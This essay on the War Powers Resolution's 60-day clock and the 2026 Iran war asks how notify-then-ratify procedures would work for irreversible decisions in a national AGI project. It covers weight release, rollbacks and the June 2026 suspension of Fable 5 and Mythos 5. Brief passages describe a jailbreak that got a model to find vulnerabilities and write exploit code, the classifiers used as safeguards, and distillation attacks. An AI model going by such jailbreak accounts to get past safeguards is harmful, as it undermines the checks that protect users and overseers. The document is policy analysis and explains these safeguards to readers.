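# Irreversible AI decisions and the limits of legislative approval after the fact

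## The War Powers clock and what it takes for granted

The War Powers Resolution is a US federal law that applies when a president sends armed forces into fighting that Congress has not authorised. Congress passed it in 1973 over President Nixon's veto. Under the law, the president can act first but must report to Congress within 48 hours and end the operation after about 60 days unless Congress has approved it.

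The same sequence is a natural candidate for emergency decisions in a government programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Officials might learn that a rival state is about to put a stronger system into use, and have days or hours to respond. Legislatures seldom move that fast, so letting officials act first and answer for it later has some appeal. But the legislature must still be able to change something by refusing approval, as it can when troops come home after a lost vote. Some decisions about AI may be irreversible, and it is an open question how much of the procedure would still work in those cases.

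### How the clock runs

Congress wrote the Resolution while the United States was bombing Cambodia without congressional authorisation. The drafters wanted to limit the president's power to use force abroad but leave him room to respond to an attack or other emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2015). They settled on a series of deadlines.

Under section 4(a)(1), the president has 48 hours to report to Congress after US forces enter, without authorisation, either hostilities or a situation that clearly points to imminent hostilities. Section 5(b) sets a withdrawal clock, a statutory deadline after which an unapproved act must end. The president must "terminate any use" of the forces within 60 days of the report, or of the date the report was due, if that is earlier. As the Brookings Institution fellow Anderson (2026) points out in *Law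 and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, a president who takes the full 48 hours to report therefore gets 62 days from the start of the fighting.

According to the official text on GovInfo, the federal government's publishing service, the deadline lifts if Congress declares war or passes a specific authorisation, if it extends the period by law, or if an armed attack on the United States leaves it physically unable to meet. The strongest feature of the design is that the operation has to stop if Congress does nothing, so the burden of winning a vote falls on the president. The president may add up to 30 days to withdraw the troops, but not to persuade Congress, and must certify in writing that the troops' safety requires the extra time.

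Congress also wanted a way to stop a war before day 60. Under section 5(c), the president must remove the forces if Congress directs it by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and which does not go to the president for signature or veto. The Supreme Court cast doubt on this mechanism in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, when it held that Congress can impose new legal obligations only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, notes that nobody has litigated section 5(c) and that some scholars think *Chadha* may not apply to it. Still, the conventional view is that section 5(c) is probably unconstitutional.

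Congress responded that year by giving the Senate a fast procedure for joint resolutions, which go to the president and have the force of law. The president can veto them, though, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*, an article in the online law journal Just Security, describes the result as an inversion of the constitutional scheme, because Congress now needs a supermajority to stop a war that a president once needed a majority in Congress to start. The automatic 60-day cut-off is therefore the only part of the Resolution that, on paper, still ends a war without the president's consent or a two-thirds vote.

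### Three assumptions

The procedure rests on three assumptions about military operations that Congress had little reason to spell out in 1973.

One assumption is that the act lasts. A deadline on day 60 can affect only something that is still going on, and many emergency operations end before then. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One* draws on a New York University review of every unclassified 48-hour report. Nearly 40 of the reports concerned actual or imminent hostilities in which the president gave the purpose as answering a threat, protecting Americans or their property, or carrying out a rescue. In 30 of these, the operation was over within one or two days, before the president had filed the report, so Congress learned of it only after it had ended.

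Just Security argues from these figures for shortening the clock. Two bills from the Biden years would cut it to 20 days, and the article suggests that under a week would be enough, since real self-defence is either brief or grows into a war that Congress can authorise quickly. A shorter clock is a sensible response to long unauthorised wars, but no clock, however short, would make a difference to an act that is complete on its first day.

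The Resolution also assumes that someone can stop the act. The president can order soldiers and ships home. The 30-day extension allows for the time and possible danger involved in withdrawing, but it still depends on commanders being able to carry out the withdrawal. Even in war the assumption holds only partly, because the enemy has no duty to stop fighting when U.S. forces do.

Finally, the clock works only if stopping the war when Congress votes can still prevent most of the harm. Section 5(b) requires termination but provides no remedy for the 60 days already past. That is tolerable if most of the harm in an unauthorised war comes from continuing it, through further deaths, further spending and a deeper commitment.

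War satisfies this last condition only in part. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 had killed 13 American service members and thousands of people in Iran by early May, Just Security reported, and had spread to several other countries. The opening strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). President Donald Trump's report reached Congress on 2 March. No vote after that report could have given Congress a say in killing another country's head of state, or in the retaliation that followed. The clock could still protect Congress's say over the rest of the war. The procedure's value depends roughly on how much of the war remains, which in a long war is a large part.

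### The clock in the Iran war

The report was made on 2 March, so the deadline fell on 1 May. By then Congress had neither authorised the operation nor ordered a halt. Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* reports that a resolution to end the operation or make Trump seek approval failed in the Senate on 30 April by 47 votes to 50. Trump did not use the 30-day extension. He wrote to Congress on 1 May that he had ordered a ceasefire on 7 April, that US and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since, and that the hostilities "have terminated". The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, had already told senators that a ceasefire pauses or stops the clock.

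Trump also told reporters that day that every earlier president had thought the law "totally unconstitutional", according to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"*. The letter did not rely on that claim, which the record contradicts. In 1980, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel accepted that Congress may set a 60-day limit, as Just Security notes.

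So the dispute was over whether the fighting had ended, and that depended on the meaning of "hostilities", which the Resolution leaves undefined. The House committee that drafted the Resolution chose the word because it was broader than "armed conflict", and explained in its report that it covered a confrontation with no shots fired but "a clear and present danger of armed conflict". Since 1975 the executive branch has preferred a narrower meaning, in which units are actively exchanging fire.

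Just Security argues that the letter fails on either reading. The US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April, and the Supreme Court treated a blockade as an act of war during the Civil War. On 19 April a US destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian-flagged ship, which marines then seized. The Office of Senator Kelly's *Letter to OLC* (2026) makes much the same case to the Office of Legal Counsel. Anderson adds that imminent involvement in hostilities is enough under the statute, even without an exchange of fire, and that Trump was threatening to resume strikes at a moment's notice. The statute's text and the facts strongly favor the critics.

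Earlier administrations had made similar arguments. The Reagan administration treated its clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988 as separate incidents, each with its own count. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, calls restarting the count "salami slicing". The Obama administration argued in 2011 that air strikes on Libya were not hostilities. The new element in 2026 was declaring hostilities over while the navy was still enforcing a blockade.

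On 3 June the House voted 215 to 208 for a concurrent resolution directing withdrawal, and the Senate followed on 23 June by 50 to 48. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that it was the first such directive to clear both chambers since the Resolution was enacted in 1973. A White House official replied that the hostilities were over anyway and that the measure had no force of law, a claim that was hard to dismiss after *Chadha*.

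Fighting resumed on 7 July. Trump notified Congress in a letter dated 10 July, and his administration regarded this as starting a new 60-day window (The Straits Times, *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*, 2026). Later that month the House voted a second time to halt military action, and the Senate rejected a similar measure (Newsday, *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*, 2026). Even on the administration's count, the second window closed in early September. On 24 September the Senate rejected another House-passed resolution, 49 to 50. The same day, an Iranian American advocacy group asked a federal court to declare the war illegal (Hurowitz, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*, 2026). The two sides were still exchanging strikes in late November. By 3 December the blockade had turned back or diverted 163 commercial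 vessels, according to the US military (CBS News, *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*).

The ships could have sailed home on any day after 1 May, but the 60-day clock did not lead to their withdrawal. Two weaknesses explain most of this. The official bound by the deadline also decided whether the act had ended. Nobody could reliably enforce a different answer, because courts had dismissed earlier suits over the 60-day limit without ruling on the merits, and it was unclear who had standing to bring a new one.

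Anderson argues that the law still has some effect. Trump adjusted the pace of operations and the way officials described them so that he would appear to comply. The risk of a lawsuit and the president's need for money from Congress both grow as a war drags on. Anderson also argues that the June resolution, though not binding, has legal effects because courts may read it as proof that Congress opposes the war. This is a fair defence of the clock as a slow, partial restraint, but all of these pressures take months to build, so the defence applies only to acts that last for months.

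The two bills that would shorten the clock also aim to fix the enforcement problem. They would automatically cut off funds for unauthorised operations, without a vote, and a criminal statute would back the ban on spending. Congress forced an end to the bombing of Cambodia by refusing money for it. An automatic cut-off might well have changed events after 1 May, but it could not have changed anything that happened on 28 February.

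### A national AGI project

A national AGI project is a government-owned or government-directed programme to build AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The best-known American proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it on relations with China. In its annual report, the commission urged Congress to fund a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It recommended multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top defence priority for their supplies.

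At the end of 2026, a national AGI project is still a proposal, as far as the public record shows. Private companies build the most capable American systems. The nearest federal effort is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It joins the national laboratories' computers and data into an AI platform for scientific research, a narrower aim than AGI. A national project could be anything from a government laboratory to a set of companies working under federal direction. In any form, the executive branch would make decisions that company managers make now, and it would have to make some of them in an emergency.

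An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of learned numbers, its *weights*. During *training*, computers run the model on enormous quantities of data or practice tasks and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. *Deployment* means putting a trained model to work, whether for the public or inside the project. The operator can keep the weights on its own machines and let users reach the model over a network, where it can also cut them off, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. A project might also use AI systems to do much of the work of building more capable successors.

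A legislature that wants a say in such decisions can choose between two basic procedures. Under *notify-then-ratify*, which the War Powers Resolution uses, the executive acts, reports, and must stop or reverse the act unless the legislature approves it in time. *Ratification* here means approving an act already done, which gives it legal authority it may have lacked. Under *prior approval*, the act is unlawful until the legislature, or a body it has empowered, approves it. An unsuccessful 1972 Senate amendment would have applied that rule to the first use of nuclear weapons. If the legislature stays silent, an act already begun has to end under notify-then-ratify, whereas under prior approval it never lawfully begins. Notify-then-ratify lets harm occur before anyone outside the executive has looked at the decision, but prior approval can delay an urgent and justified act while legislators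 deliberate.

The Iran war does not clearly support the case for prior approval. Tess Bridgeman, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council, argued at a session summarised in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* that the date that mattered was 28 February, when the Constitution already required the president to have Congress's consent, and that the 60-day clock is only a backstop for presidents who skip that step. If so, the requirement for prior approval failed before the clock did. A president willing to ignore a deadline may be just as willing to ignore a requirement to get permission, and any rule for an AGI project would face the same problem.

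The case for treating some AI decisions differently has to rest on what happens when officials do obey. If Trump had followed the critics' reading of the law on 1 May, the blockade would have ended and the July strikes would not have happened. An official who published a model's weights and lost the vote 60 days later could also comply by taking down the original file, but every copy already downloaded would still work.

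## When a decision can still be undone

A withdrawal clock can only require an official to stop. Whether stopping helps depends on how much of the harm can still be prevented or repaired at that point, which varies widely between decisions.

### Stopping and undoing

A government can close a coal-fired power station in a day, but some of the greenhouse gas the station has emitted will stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Calling off a naval blockade ends most of the harm at once, although it does not bring back the trade already lost.

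In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) suggests treating irreversibility as a matter of degree, measured by what it would cost to reverse an effect. Any choice is irreversible if described narrowly enough, because time runs in one direction. A couple who spend July in Greece, for example, can never spend that July anywhere else. People can often restore developed land or regrow a forest if they are willing to pay, but no amount of money can bring back people killed by air pollution. Permanence alone doesn't justify special care either, since some permanent losses, such as losing a wisdom tooth, are too minor to need a law.

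Governments often could physically reverse a decision but will not, because of the expense or the politics. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge and later a Supreme Court justice, described this problem in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989). US law requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before starting it. A court can order an agency that skipped the study to do it late, but Breyer doubted that a late study would change much. Officials are less likely to abandon a project that is nearly complete than one that has just begun, which Breyer attributed to a "psychological instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". He concluded that courts should consider this risk when deciding whether to halt work in the meantime.

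A legislature voting on day 60 faces the same instinct in officials and in its own members. If an agency has spent those 60 days reorganising its work around a new AI system, switching it off may be very hard politically, even if it is technically trivial.

Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that a loss can be irreparable because the available remedy is inadequate or because outsiders can never know whether it is adequate. Legislators are outsiders to a secret government project, so if officials reported that they had completely reversed an act, the legislature might have no way to check.

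The *recoverable share* combines these distinctions in one quantity. It is the fraction of a decision's harm that can still be avoided when the legislature votes, so it is 1 if a refusal would prevent all the harm and 0 if a refusal would prevent none. An estimate should include only the harm that a government would actually prevent after losing the vote. A reversal that is possible but that no government would pay for does not increase the share.

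### The value of keeping a choice open

The standard economic argument for caution about irreversible acts comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They imagined officials deciding whether to keep a redwood forest or let loggers clear it, without yet knowing what the forest is worth. The officials can still allow logging next year if they keep the forest, but they cannot get it back once it is cleared. Arrow and Fisher argued that officials should therefore reduce the expected benefits of clearing to account for the lost choice. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists use the term *irreversibility effect* for the finding that a decision-maker who expects to learn more before the next choice should choose a more reversible option today.

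Suppose, for example, that an act yields 10 now and later brings either a gain of 20 or a loss of 40, with equal probability. An official who waits gives up the 10 but learns which outcome would follow before deciding.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way to undo it | 10 + ½(20) + ½(−40) | 0 |
| Wait, then act only if the news is good | ½(20) + ½(0) | 10 |
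| Act now, and undo the act if the news is bad | 10 + ½(20) + ½(0) | 20 |

The payoffs and the odds are the same in every row. Acting first beats waiting by 10 if the official can undo the act, and waiting beats acting first by 10 if not. The War Powers Resolution assumes a case close to the bottom row.

The gain from waiting is called *option value*, or more exactly quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on the costs and benefits of environmental policy, defines it as the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the two immediate commitments. Here those commitments are acting now and ruling the act out for good. Both are worth 0 and waiting is worth 10, so the option value is 10. The argument doesn't depend on risk aversion, because the official in the example only adds up averages.

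The argument for waiting requires that waiting brings information. If no news arrives, an official who waits will face an average outcome of −10, decline to act and end up with 0. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing when the ignorance cannot be resolved. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher's result concerns information that arrives with time, whether or not the development goes ahead. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, examines the opposite case, in which only an irreversible commitment produces the information, and shows that the argument for waiting can then disappear. Charlier's example is the release of genetically modified organisms. An AI system whose faults appear only in wide use would raise the same difficulty.

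A limited trial sometimes avoids the choice between full commitment and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, treats a pilot as a third option. In the example above, suppose that only acting reveals the outcome, but the official can act at a tenth of full scale and expand if the news is good. The trial yields 1 now. Good news then brings the full 20 and bad news brings a loss of 4, so the trial is worth 1 + 10 − 2 = 9, compared with 0 for either full irreversible commitment or waiting. This works only if a small trial can do no more than a small amount of harm.

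*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also repeats a warning from the management literature that a sequence of decisions is not always an option. For it to be one, someone must have a credible right to decide later, the possible loss must be bounded, and the later decision must still matter. A vote on day 60 can fail any of these conditions. In the Iran war, Congress's right to refuse was not credible. If a model's weights have already been published, that right might be credible, but the vote would still come too late to matter.

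The theory has held up fairly well. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, as long as information is worth more to people who have more flexibility. It can fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) gave subjects an investment problem and found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information later will choose less irreversible positions first. An official who gets the credit for acting while others bear the harm has less reason to behave this way.

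### A rule for acting first

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) turns option value into a principle for regulators. When a harm is irreversible and they do not know how large or likely it is, they should give something up now to keep the ability to prevent it later. In an emergency, they mostly give up time. A country that requires prior approval has to wait while its legislature decides, and the question is when that delay is worthwhile.

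A simple rule, offered here as an illustration and not as an established result, is that acting first is tolerable when

**q(1 − r)H < D**

where *q* is the chance that the legislature will refuse, *r* is the recoverable share, *H* is the harm if the act turns out to be one it should refuse, and *D* is the expected cost of delay. The left side is the harm that the country should expect to be stuck with if officials act first. Delay costs nothing when the act was a bad idea, so *D* should already allow for that possibility. It also depends on how quickly the legislature can decide, since two days of delay usually cost less than sixty.

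If there is a 30% chance that the legislature will refuse approval, and acting without it would do 100 units of harm, the expected loss from acting first depends on how much of the harm is recoverable. If 90% is recoverable, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3 units. If none is, the expected loss is 30. When waiting for approval would cause a loss of 5, officials may act first in the recoverable case but should get permission in the irrecoverable one. When waiting would cause a loss of 40, acting first is tolerable in both cases. Sufficient urgency can therefore justify acting first even when the decision is irreversible.

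The recoverable share also changes with time. Suppose it starts at 1 and decays as exp(−*t*/30), with *t* in days, so a little over 3% of what remains is lost each day. The table shows the results for the deadlines in the War Powers debate, again with *q* = 0.3 and *H* = 100.

| Day of the vote | Corresponding deadline | Recoverable share | Expected loss from acting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The 48-hour report | 94% | 1.9 |
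| 7 | About the limit suggested in Just Security | 79% | 6.2 |
| 20 | The two reform bills | 51% | 14.6 |
| 60 | The present clock | 14% | 25.9 |

If the loss from delay is 5, the legislature would have to vote within about five and a half days for acting before the vote to be tolerable, so even a seven-day deadline would be slightly too long. Under a 60-day deadline, officials could act first on a decision where only about 14% of the harm was still avoidable by the time of the vote.

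The smooth curve is an assumption. Some harm builds up steadily, as it does in an occupation, and a shorter clock prevents much of it. With other acts, everything that could be undone becomes permanent within an hour, so shortening the clock from 60 days to 7 doesn't help. The recoverable share could also start well below 1, as it did in Iran, where the opening strikes killed the country's leader.

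The size of the harm matters as much as its permanence. If *H* is 1,000 instead of 100, an act that is 90% recoverable has the same expected loss, 30, as the wholly irrecoverable act in the earlier example. A separate principle of Sunstein's calls for special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. A decision can therefore need prior approval even if officials could reverse most of its effects.

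### When waiting is irreversible too

In the example of the uncertain act, waiting looked attractive because the possible gain of 20 was still available later. If the opportunity closes while the official waits, waiting is worth 0, no better than acting now. If the opportunity stays open but waiting causes a permanent loss of 15, waiting is worth −5, so acting now is better even though the official cannot undo it.

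In climate policy, both acting and waiting can cause irreversible losses, and people who accept the same theory disagree about which to choose. Emissions accumulate, so a country that waits for better science may lose the chance to prevent some of the warming. But money spent on new equipment can't be recovered either, and Sunstein notes that a shift away from fossil fuels could increase reliance on nuclear power, which has permanent risks too. Judge Richard Posner used the option argument to support early cuts in emissions, while some economists have used it to support holding back. Sunstein favors early action on climate, but he bases this on the likely size of the losses on each side, because irreversibility on one side isn't enough to decide the question.

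American courts ran into the same problem with injunctions, orders that halt a project while a case continues. Some appeals courts used to presume that environmental harm was irreparable and that they should therefore halt the project, unless the halt would itself cause irreparable harm. Blocking a logging road, for instance, might keep crews from removing diseased trees and let the disease spread through a national forest. The Supreme Court rejected the presumption in the 1980s and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides, though it accepted that environmental damage is often permanent.

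For an AGI project, this means that *D* deserves the same scrutiny as *H*. Much of the loss from a delay may be recoverable. A government office that gets a useful new system a week late loses little more than a week's benefit. If the system is needed to stop a cyberattack that is already spreading, the same week could be decisive. Officials may also say that a delay will give a rival a permanent lead, and if they are right, that loss belongs in *D* too. The rule does not automatically favor waiting, and anyone who uses it to argue that waiting is always safe has ignored *D*.

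A country may still have good reason to limit its own freedom of action. Sunstein calls this *precommitment value*, and the usual illustration is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Requiring prior approval can work the same way. The legislature expects officials under pressure to overrate the urgency of acting, so it removes the choice in advance. But the requirement also binds officials when the emergency is real, which is a serious objection to any absolute ban on acting before approval.

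### Guesses, and who makes them

Nobody can measure the four inputs for an unprecedented AI decision. The probability that a legislature will refuse is at best an informed guess, and the harm could range from embarrassment to mass death. A single figure for *H* also hides the differences between deaths, lost revenue and damage to democratic government. That matters under Sunstein's second conception of irreversibility, which concerns losses that money cannot replace, such as a species or a wild river. He argues that people still make trade-offs involving these things but should know what they are trading.

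In a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, which the OECD chapter summarises, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest. But option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forest benefits the rest of the world. A survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa found a much larger effect. The cost of committing now, without another year to learn, was more than 75% of what respondents would pay on average for the improvement. Two studies cannot settle how large option value usually is, and neither concerns AI. Still, the Costa Rican result suggests that errors in *H* are likely to matter most, and that a careful estimate of *r* cannot make up for them.

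In this test, *q* has to be the chance that a well-informed legislature would have refused if officials had asked beforehand. Once an act is finished, legislators may approve it simply because refusing would achieve nothing. An official who expects this could set *q* at 0.04. With *H* at 100 and nothing recoverable, the expected loss would be only 4, so the act would pass if delay would cause a loss of 5, precisely because the act was irreversible.

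Project officials have the best information and the most at stake. They would supply most of the estimates and would usually want to go ahead, so they have reason to overstate how damaging a delay would be and how easily the decision could be reversed, much as the president had reason to declare the Iran hostilities over. An opposition party can exaggerate the harm, and legislators of any party may prefer a procedure that spares them a difficult vote.

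One partial remedy is to calculate how large an input would have to be to change the answer. With *q* = 0.3, *H* = 100 and *D* = 5, acting first is tolerable only if more than about 83% of the harm is recoverable, so officials would have to show that at least that much could still be avoided on the day of the vote. Outside engineers can test a claim like that more easily than they can judge whether the true figure is 60% or 70%, and they can often do so before any emergency.

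A different approach relies less on the officials' numbers. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a developer that is scaling up a risky technology and cannot scale it back down. The developer and a regulator both learn as the technology grows and time passes, but the developer may know more. It may also gain more than society does if things go well, or ignore part of the harm if they go badly. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by setting an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns.

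The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows. A developer more willing to take risks will usually go up to the cap. If the developer holds back, it probably has bad news or sees value in waiting for more information, and society benefits either way. The regulator therefore does not need to know the developer's private estimates. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the policies with this worst-case guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator never has reason to abandon partway through, which is an advantage given Breyer's point about half-built projects.

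As its authors acknowledge, the proof does not settle the hard political questions of where to set the limit, who should decide and how to enforce it. It also assumes that the technology can expand gradually. An operator can give a thousand users access to a model before a million, so a legislature could authorise the expansion in steps. But publishing the model's weights gives everyone who downloads them the whole model from the first day.

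## Putting a model into service

An operator that keeps a model's weights has much more control over the model than one that publishes them. ChatGPT and most other popular AI services are *hosted models*, meaning that their operators keep the weights. In June 2026 the US government forced a company to switch off a hosted model three days after its launch. This is the best evidence so far of how much of a deployment a government can undo.

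### What the operator can change

Users of a hosted model send requests to a data centre and receive only the model's answers. Because every request passes through machines the operator controls, the operator can change how it handles the next one. It can refuse requests from everyone or from particular accounts, limit the model to approved users, add filters, or restore an earlier version.

On 9 June, Anthropic, an American AI company, launched two models built on the same weights: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Fable 5 came with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. Anthropic set them to catch requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and to pass those requests to an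 older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, can go further with its GPT-5.6 models. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that OpenAI's systems can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and can trigger a review of all the account's activity.

An operator rolls back completely by sending every request to the older model. To do this, the operator must have kept the older weights and have enough computers to run them. Customers get a weaker system, and software they built around the newer one may stop working properly. A rollback changes only future answers.

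### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had told the government about the planned launch several times and officials had not objected, according to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a *jailbreak* its researchers had found, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Officials spent hours the next morning trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The source said the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

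According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. It barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer and left its older models running. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

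The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department often uses these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two grounds for it in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026): a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about exports that foreign military intelligence might use. Both were a stretch, since the department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress when the letter was sent would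 also have given the department the power it was claiming. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not explain in the letter why he thought the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The concern turned out to be Amazon's jailbreak, in which researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but an outside security executive who read Amazon's report also told Axios that the response seemed out of proportion. An administration official replied that no other model had reached the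 level of Mythos.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to argue that it had already fixed the problem. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official who said that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), disagreed and asked for more. The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. More than 100 American companies and agencies began to regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The Commerce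 Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return on 1 July.

The episode shows that a government can have a hosted model switched off within hours, even when the operator objects. It is much weaker evidence about recovering from harm, because Anthropic knew of no harmful result from a jailbreak and nobody has publicly shown one. The shutdown was also easy because few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products were still available.

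The government was also an outsider that wanted the model stopped. In a national AGI project, the same people in the executive would decide to launch the model and be responsible for switching it off. The president was in a similar position in the Iran war.

The suspension was itself an emergency act by the executive, and a withdrawal clock would have suited it well because officials could restore access at any time. Bove (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the return of access put the market back where it had been. Some losses were permanent, including 19 days of use and some foreign trust. European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said that the EU needed its own AI. But the order had no end date and applied "until further notice". Six days after it was issued, four members of the House of Representatives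 sent a letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), asking for its factual basis, the criteria for lifting it and the name of whoever would decide. The order ended before Congress had voted on it, and a 60-day clock would not have required a vote by then.

### GPT-5.6 and the alternative of starting small

The government handled OpenAI's next model differently. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that the reason was "Mythos-like" capability. On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model to about 20 government-approved companies, and CAISI tested it further. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company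 had made many changes during its talks with officials (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

It is unclear whether this counted as permission. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, and a White House official then objected that "no such permission is required or granted". A presidential order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing of AI models. But OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's product, so calling the agreement "voluntary" overstates OpenAI's freedom to refuse. In practice the arrangement was close to prior approval by the executive, without a statute or any role for Congress.

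Users lost some time in both episodes. OpenAI complained that the limit kept its best tools from network defenders and others, and that loss belongs in *D*, the cost of delay. But no customer had to give up a system already in use, and if the tests had found a serious fault, OpenAI would have had to deal with about 20 companies, whereas Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

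### What a shutdown leaves behind

Switching a model off does not undo its work. Stripe, the payments company, reported that during early testing Fable 5 took one day to make a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. If officials shut down a model after a job like that, the altered code stays in use. Engineers could restore a backup, but they would lose whatever colleagues had added since. Checking the work without the model could take far longer than the model took to do it. Other actions, such as a missile strike or a payment to a criminal, may be impossible to undo.

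An operator also cannot take back information, though the damage can sometimes be repaired. If a model reveals a flaw in a program, the program's owner can fix it, and the information loses most of its value once users install the update. Instructions for making a dangerous virus would stay dangerous. The most an operator can do is find out who received them, and this becomes harder if the legislature acts slowly. Anthropic keeps records of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days and then, in almost all cases, deletes them, so by day 60 most records from the first month would be gone.

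Competitors may also have trained on the model's answers. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, one of them, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic competes with these companies and lobbies for export controls, but US security agencies have since made similar accusations. CyberScoop reported that in September the agencies named six Chinese firms and described distillation as the core of the firms' development strategy.

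It is less certain how much ability a competitor gains through distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, thinks the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves. Still, a shutdown only cuts off new answers, and a competitor can keep training on those it has saved.

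A shutdown may also fail to reach every copy of the weights. Anthropic's June shutdown covered the access it sells through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but a thief would not cooperate. Theft by insiders is a real danger. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Once an outsider has the weights, switching off the original does not stop them from running their copy, just as it would not if the operator had published the weights. A government project might also place copies on military networks or with allies, and would then have to rely on other people to delete them.

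Unlike the other losses, dependence leaves officials able to switch the model off. It still reduces the recoverable share, because it makes them unwilling to do so.

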